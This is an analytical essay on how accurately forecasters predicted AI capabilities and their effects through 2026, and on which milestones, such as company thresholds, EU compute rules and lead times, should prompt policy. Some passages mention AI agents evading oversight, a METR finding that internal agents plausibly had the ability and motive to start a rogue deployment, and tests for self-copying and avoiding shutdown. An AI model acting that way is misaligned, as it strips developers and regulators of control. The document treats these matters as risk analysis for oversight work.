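Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of the ranges contained the outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. (The OSWorld outcome was corrected from 66.3 percent after publication, so its last figure may be slightly off.) For revenue, only 58 percent did. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, and the true one was about \$6.4 billion. But many respondents had also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given only \$19.2 billion.

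The contrast is partly due to the units, because a test score can't go above 100 percent and revenue has no upper limit. The median forecast for Cybench implied that the best model would fail 38 percent of the tasks, but it failed 18 percent. The forecast failure rate was therefore off by a factor of about two, as was the revenue forecast.

Respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models. They gave a 60 percent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and only 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Nobody could score the question about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

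Most respondents followed AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were probably more optimistic about rapid progress than almost anyone else, but they still underestimated revenue by half.

### *AI 2027* at three quarters of the speed

The AI Futures Project grades its own scenario, AI 2027, which it published in April 2025 with dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast each measure moved relative to the scenario. If a measure took eight months to reach a level that it reached in six months in the scenario, its pace would be 75 percent.

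In February the group estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's, which means a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July, as more data came in, it revised the estimate to about 75 percent, or about 16 months. By August its range was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

Forecasts of capability were not consistently more accurate than forecasts of its effects. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about \$20 billion, slightly more than the \$18 billion predicted. The group's worst error was greatly overestimating how fast public attention to AI would grow. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026,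 but there is no sign that it has.

Even a capability forecast can be hard to grade. METR's time horizons were advancing at 104 percent of the predicted pace when measured against one forecast curve and 66 percent against another. The 66 percent figure uses the graph the forecasters originally published, which contained an error, while the 104 percent figure uses a trajectory their model actually produced. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose both, but a critic and a supporter of the forecast could still cite the same data for opposite conclusions.

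### Kokotajlo's essay from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay describes chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of models that divide up a task, and, in 2026, useful AI assistants. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Predictions further ahead were less accurate, with 7 of 9 fully right for 2022 but 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough.

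Narayanan and Kapoor cite the essay as evidence that technology is easier to predict than its social effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call the technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say the social ones mostly didn't even get the direction of change right. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to become so effective that the internet would split into separate territories, each with its own censorship. He also took for granted that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

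Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo conceded the point about propaganda, though he thinks its true extent is hard to know. He also agreed that he had expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did. But he denied that he had generally exaggerated AI's effects. He had predicted that AI would not speed up economic growth by 2026, and he had underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

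Both descriptions are fair, because they concern different effects. Kokotajlo predicted AI's effect on output well, though he underestimated the number of users. He did badly at predicting how governments, campaigns and technology companies would behave. Similarly, *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents predicted too little revenue or about the right amount, and too much public reaction.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

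Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but even Cotra made a capability forecast that soon looked too low. On January 14, 2026, when the longest AI time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on March 5 Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative.

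METR's estimate had not passed 24 hours, and its error bars were very wide. Cotra's stronger evidence was that the model had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. With ten months left, it no longer seemed plausible that AI agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

By December, frontier models could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the January forecast of 24 hours was too low and the March forecast of 100 hours was too high. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the January forecast was a little under three months behind and the March forecast nearly five months ahead, so a forecast can miss by many hours and still be off by only a few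 months.

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey overcorrected similarly. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 percent below the eventual result before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and about 10 percent above it after o3's surprisingly high score.

### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid putting dates on their predictions, but evidence from 2026 can test two predictions in their 2025 essay. One was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They reasoned that good forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the uncertainty that the available information cannot remove.

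The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most direct test, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

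Other comparisons are slightly more favorable to AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute had to extrapolate how well superforecasters would have done on newer questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests.

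Taken literally, the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people has held so far, because AI has only matched them. The evidence also isn't specific to geopolitics, since Metaculus included questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. But AI closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, so the prediction will probably fail soon unless there is a ceiling close to human performance.

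Even then, people could dispute whether AI's lead was meaningful. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters, but predicts only a modest practical gain. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of an event at 50 percent, and the event then happens. By the essay's rough estimates, the best possible AI would have put the chance at 54 to 62 percent.

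Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study that found prediction markets only slightly better than simple statistical models, also expects a low ceiling on forecasting skill. But he argues in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that such a ceiling would reveal little about AI in general. Nobody can be much better than anyone else at a game of pure luck, so a machine's failure to win at one is no evidence that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could come true without adding much support for their wider thesis.

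### Persuading people against their own interest

Reeves considers persuasion a more meaningful test. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). If Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI wouldn't beat trained people at persuasion, these results would have refuted that prediction.

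The prediction was specifically about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". Donating is an action that costs money, unlike changing your mind in a debate, but most donors would deny that giving to a good cause harms their interests. The study therefore doesn't settle the literal prediction, but it does make it much less plausible, because the skills involved in raising money for a charity and for a fraud presumably overlap. A direct test would require researchers to talk people into harming themselves, which no ethics board should approve.

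In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The result is more consistent with the failure of Kokotajlo's prediction about propaganda than with the fears behind that prediction. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it doesn't test whether AI is more persuasive than people.

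### New science before 2029

In July 2025, members of both camps attended a workshop to find strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* published their shared expectations in Asterisk, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They expected that AI able to do virtually everything top humans can do would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". The three from *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", because their median dates for such AI were between 2030 and 2035.

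Ten months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled VP versus VNP, a problem about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

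The same month, a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that a separate proof of a more general version, found without AI, appeared the same day. This is weak evidence about independent discovery, because a person and a model worked together. The Navier–Stokes result is closer to independent discovery, but its independence is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

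Whether the joint expectation has failed depends on what "independently" means. If AI must choose its own question, run physical experiments and recognize which results matter, these proofs don't count, and the rejected papers by AI agents suggest that it can't do all of this yet. But if AI only has to find the main ideas and prove an important new result after somebody sets the problem, it has already done so in mathematics, more than two years before the date in the statement. I think the second reading is more natural. Under that reading, both sides underestimated AI, and the rest of their forecast, about jobs and daily life, has held up better.

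### Easier to predict, or only easier to score?

A benchmark has a current score and a history, so a forecaster can extend the trend for a year and rarely be far off. Epoch AI suspects that respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Forecasters have also done badly on capabilities without such a score, such as independent discovery, and people can't agree on whether the forecast failed.

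Some effects also seem unpredictable because the measure is poor. The survey question about public concern used a poll that asks people to name the country's most important problem, so it doesn't count someone who is very worried about AI but more worried about the cost of living. Poor measures explain only part of the difference, though, because revenue is as easy to score as any benchmark and forecasters still missed it by half.

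Predicting no change is usually safe, which further complicates the comparison. When *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. If there were a 10 percent chance of a transformation each year, a person who always predicted no change would be right nine years in ten without knowing anything about AI. Kokotajlo's correct prediction about economic growth deserves only modest credit for the same reason.

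Bolder predictions about effects have often failed because forecasters inferred them from a capability. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger reports that, ten years later, AI has changed radiologists' work but not replaced them.

A much longer record would be needed to compare the two kinds of forecast properly. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, made 69 of them from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Suppose half of such a record concerned capability and half concerned effects. If $p$ is the overall success rate and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of forecasts of each kind, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

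$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_2}}$$

With 35 forecasts of each kind and a success rate of about one half, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates is about 12 percentage points. One kind would have to succeed about 24 points more often than the other before we could rule out luck with the usual 95 percent confidence. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference, we would need about 390 forecasts of each kind, or nearly 80 years of predictions at ten a year. We would actually need more, because the same unexpected events affect forecasts for the same year. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents, but it covered only one year and about a dozen outcomes.

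A good record on benchmarks also wouldn't show which side is right about risk. In that survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. They could agree on next year's scores while disagreeing about what those scores meant for the world. The joint statement had the same difficulty, and work was still under way on measures that would tell its two futures apart in advance.

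## Which milestones should prompt action?

A milestone is useful for policy only if people can tell when AI has reached it and still have time to respond. Even the first condition is hard to meet. People disagree, for example, about whether AI can "independently" discover new science. Most milestones now in use are capability thresholds, which require a developer to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. A few depend instead on how much computing power went into a model or how heavily people rely on it.

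### What companies and the EU track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework in which dangerous capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on deployment, as Toh and Jain (2026) describe in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in 2025 it added one for models that could manipulate people in high-stakes situations.

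Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. A third covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

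The remaining threshold, for sabotage by AI systems, depends on use as well as capability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act autonomously and deceive. The same model could therefore be below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it inside an AI company. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first in AI companies and later in governments.

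The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on an input. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A common approximation for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and fall just below the threshold. Developers above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

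A developer knows how much computing power it will use to train a model before training begins, so this measure gives earlier warning than any test of the finished model. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing power. Toh and Jain therefore recommend using computing power only to set a minimum level of control, and using tests of dangerous capabilities to set any further controls.

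The Act as adopted in 2024 also contains a diffusion trigger. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and one criterion is reach, which the law presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This measures breadth of use, so it would miss a model that only fifty hospitals depended on.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic can reach its research threshold in two ways. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has recorded without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling,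 and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If effective compute used to grow by a factor of $G$ a year, it would now have to grow by a factor of $G^2$. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

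Whether Anthropic had crossed this threshold by the summer is disputed. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. At that rate, two years of progress would take less than a week longer than a year. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

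METR later estimated the acceleration at a factor of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and Cotra then concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But if the speedup was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggested, it would not meet the conditions about automation and further acceleration. A threshold of exactly two is also far more precise than the available measurements.

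Anthropic's public position changed within about two weeks. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's prospectus for a planned share sale. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. On November 9, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend.

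Outsiders can't check the forecast behind that determination. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it couldn't share.

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and log all critical AI development work so that AI can check the logs for security threats. It also planned to build an internal system that finds ways around its safeguards better than the participants in its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this system in October, almost three months early. Anthropic presents stronger measures, such as security that could withstand the most capable states, only as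 recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That condition is unlikely to hold because OpenAI and Google are near the same level. The policy also requires outside review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and omits important information. Anthropic's determination concerns future models, so it may not have triggered that requirement yet. In the November 10 filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

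If a company's expectation of crossing a threshold can count as meeting it, regulators need a way to judge that expectation. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes one in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). AI models under independent control would read each developer's code, training records and research notes, then estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A high enough probability would trigger a pause, which would end once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

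This would give warning before anyone could demonstrate a dangerous capability, but it would be hard to validate. Abaluck suggests testing the forecasts on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Accuracy on those events would be weak evidence of accuracy on disasters that have never happened.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Under the April 2025 version of that framework, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. A "High" rating required safeguards before release, while "Critical" required them during development too.

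Britain's AI Security Institute said its tests on the hardened Zero Energy network supported the rating. The tests are closer to the second definition than the first, because both models attacked a hardened target on their own. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved no "Elite" challenges, which suggests that the first definition would be harder to meet.

The rating is useful for deciding how closely OpenAI should guard these models, but it came too late to serve as a warning of this autumn's attacks, some of which used cheap open models with far less of this ability. A government that waited for a "Critical" rating before helping hospitals install security updates would have been too late for the first wave of attacks. Different measures against the same danger can therefore need different triggers.

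### Matching the trigger to the danger

Sarma and colleagues advise basing security measures on capability and workforce measures on economic effects, with some qualifications. A dangerous capability matters more if it shifts the balance between attackers and defenders. Unemployment benefits and retraining can expand in response to job losses, but governments have to prepare the necessary laws, budgets and staff beforehand because these take years to put in place. Support for research, training and infrastructure should continue whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is expensive.

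They also suggest signs that long timelines need revision. One is AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. Frontier models can now finish tasks that take a person about a week, so at the current doubling time they would be able to finish two-week tasks around March 2027. Another sign is substantial automation of more than half of AI research, which outsiders currently cannot reliably measure.

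The table below applies this approach to the dangers already discussed. Lead time is the period between the first useful warning and serious harm. The figures for cyberattacks and encryption come from recent experience and official plans, while the others are rough judgments.

| Danger | What must happen first | Earliest useful indicator | Lead time | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI research | A developer hands most of its research to AI | Share of research tasks that agents complete inside the developer | Months | The developer, or evaluators with access |
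| Loss of control inside a developer | A capable model gets broad access and evades oversight | Unsanctioned actions in tests and internal use | Days to months | The developer, or evaluators with access |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers get a capable model and build an operation | Results on realistic networks, and the lag of open models | 5 to 10 months | Government institutes and outside testers |
| Broken encryption | Someone finds a better attack or builds a large quantum computer | New mathematical results, and the share of systems still using old encryption | Unknown, while replacement can take 11 years | Cryptographers, standards agencies and network companies |
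| Biological attack | A small group gets expert help, materials and practical skill | Laboratory trials of novices using current models | Months or longer | Governments and specialist laboratories |
| Job losses | AI saves teams enough time to leave posts unfilled | Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations | Probably years | Payroll companies and statistical agencies |
| Failure of a shared model | Many institutions come to depend on one model | Share of banks or hospitals using each supplier | Years to build up, none once the flaw appears | Industry regulators |
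| Cascades among agents | Connected agents act without approval | Size and number of actions agents may take alone | Months to build up, minutes once failures start | Exchanges and industry regulators |
| Harm from AI companions | Vulnerable people use them heavily | Hours per user and signs of distress | Weeks to months | Developers |
| Mistaken military strikes | Commanders choose targets faster than people can check them | Minutes of human review per target | None once an operation begins | Armed forces and their overseers |
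| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need most people's work or consent | Share of important decisions that AI makes alone | Probably years or decades | Statistical agencies and researchers |

An indicator gives enough warning only if

$$\text{lead time} > \text{time to measure} + \text{time to respond}$$

Suppose hospitals need twelve months to fix a weakness and attackers need five months to exploit a new capability. The hospitals then have to start seven months before the capability exists. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it will nearly quadruple in those seven months. A forecaster who thinks the danger begins at tasks of 160 hours should therefore raise the alarm when AI can do tasks of about 40 hours. Measurement takes time too. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, during which, by its own estimate, the company made as much progress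 as it would have made in about 22 weeks at the old rate.

The capabilities behind the dangers in the lower half of the table may already exist, so further benchmark scores give little warning of them. A regulator could ask banks today which AI suppliers they depend on.

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting any indicator trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed many supposed milestones without much change in policy, and people argue about what each one means. Judgments about capabilities can also become outdated quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations alone in areas such as cybersecurity, but by the end of the year two models were carrying out such operations on Zero Energy.

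A milestone is easy to explain away if reaching it doesn't commit anyone to act. Anthropic can define its own threshold, decide whether it has crossed it and decide what follows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had updated the definition since its previous risk report. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the first step in advance, such as an outside review that must start within two weeks, and leave larger decisions to people who have read the review's findings.

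### Acting too early and too late

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm. In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against biological misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A laboratory trial that summer found that the models of the time gave novices no significant benefit. The protections may therefore have been premature, but they were in place when much stronger models arrived.

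Early restrictions can do much more harm. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than startups, barriers to open-source development, and limits on the use of AI for defense. Nobody can count the inventions that people don't pursue because of restrictions. Restrictions can also obstruct research on risk, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model.

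If a government acts too late, dangerous systems may spread without safeguards, and it can't recall an open-weight model. Some people conclude that preparation is always cheaper than regret, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, that argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. A simple calculation sets a limit. If a measure costs $C$ a year and prevents a fraction $e$ of a loss $L$, it is worthwhile when the annual probability of the loss, $p$, satisfies

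$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

A rule that costs \$2 billion a year and prevents half of a \$100 billion loss pays for itself if the annual probability of that loss is above 4 percent. For a cheap, reversible measure the required probability is much lower, so people can agree on it while disagreeing about the risk. The calculation is least helpful for extinction, because the loss $L$ has no agreed value.

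### Would a milestone end the argument?

A 2024 study gives little reason to expect that. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Eleven were skeptical (nine superforecasters and two subject experts), and eleven were concerned (all experts). For eight weeks in spring 2023, they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

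The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent. One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in AI, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair, though a clear discovery might move people more. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities seemed even less likely to change minds.

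The skeptics and the concerned group understood each other's arguments well but started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought humanity's prospects would be poor once AI far surpassed humans. The skeptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, however, they gave similar chances of severe harm from AI, 30 percent for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

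METR has since reported something close to that discovery. Its *Progress Report* (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, running without human knowledge. This is weaker than showing that they could avoid shutdown, so a skeptic could reasonably remain unconvinced. Governments that wait for a milestone to produce consensus may wait indefinitely, so they would do better to agree in advance on what to do if one is reached.

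### Resilience and pacing

Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defenses that work no matter which model causes the harm. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and the short lag between frontier and open-weight models supports that expectation. They therefore want protection that doesn't depend on aligning every model or keeping it from attackers. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack whether criminals used a frontier model, an old one or no AI at all, so the backups are useful even if forecasts of AI progress prove wrong.

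The main objection is that resilience has to spread too, often through the same slow institutions that leave old weaknesses unfixed, which is a good reason to start building it before any capability milestone. Resilience also offers little protection against a harm from which society can't recover, so it can't replace controls inside AI companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. Under his proposals, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

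Such a wait would delay AI progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the old model makes research $s_1$ times as fast as people working alone, the new one makes it $s_2$ times as fast, and the wait lasts $w$, then the next model is late by

$$\text{delay} = w\left(1 - \frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

If the current model gives a twofold speedup and the new one a threefold speedup, a 90-day wait delays the next model by 30 days. If the new model gave a tenfold speedup, the delay would be 72 days. The rule would therefore slow developers most when a new model would speed up their work the most. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it could give evaluators time to finish a serious review.

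David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that leading companies would shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. This is partly justified where small firms would have to pay for the same testing, but the waiting period would mainly affect the leaders. Getting rivals to wait too is a harder problem. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will accept evaluators on site but won't slow down alone, and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. A national law would make American developers wait, but not Chinese ones, whose best open model was only about three months behind in December.

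### Measurements still missing

Public data on AI use inside developers are too sparse for either approach. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record how many experiments their agents run and for how long, how much code the agents write, how often they make mistakes, and what kinds of research problems staff give them. Companies could keep the details private but use a standard format, so that a regulator could compare their records. No company has much reason to go first, because the figures could help competitors or invite regulation. METR's access to internal models and usage data at four developers shows that outsiders can measure this use, but the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic show that the public may see little of the results.

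Surveys also measure depth of use by sector poorly. The figures for factory workers are noisy, and figures for nurses or bank staff would probably be no better. Larger samples would help. Surveys should also ask whether AI only drafts a decision or makes it, and which company supplies the model.

How quickly organizations adopt defenses may be the most useful missing number for forecasting cyberattack risk. Suppose that every $h$ days, half of the hospitals that are still vulnerable install a security fix. The share still exposed after $t$ days is $2^{-t/h}$. If attackers need 150 days to exploit a new capability, about 31 of 1,000 vulnerable hospitals would still be exposed by then when $h$ is 30 days, compared with 315 when it is 90. Software suppliers could estimate $h$ from the update requests they already receive, and a health ministry could publish it every month without identifying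 any hospital.
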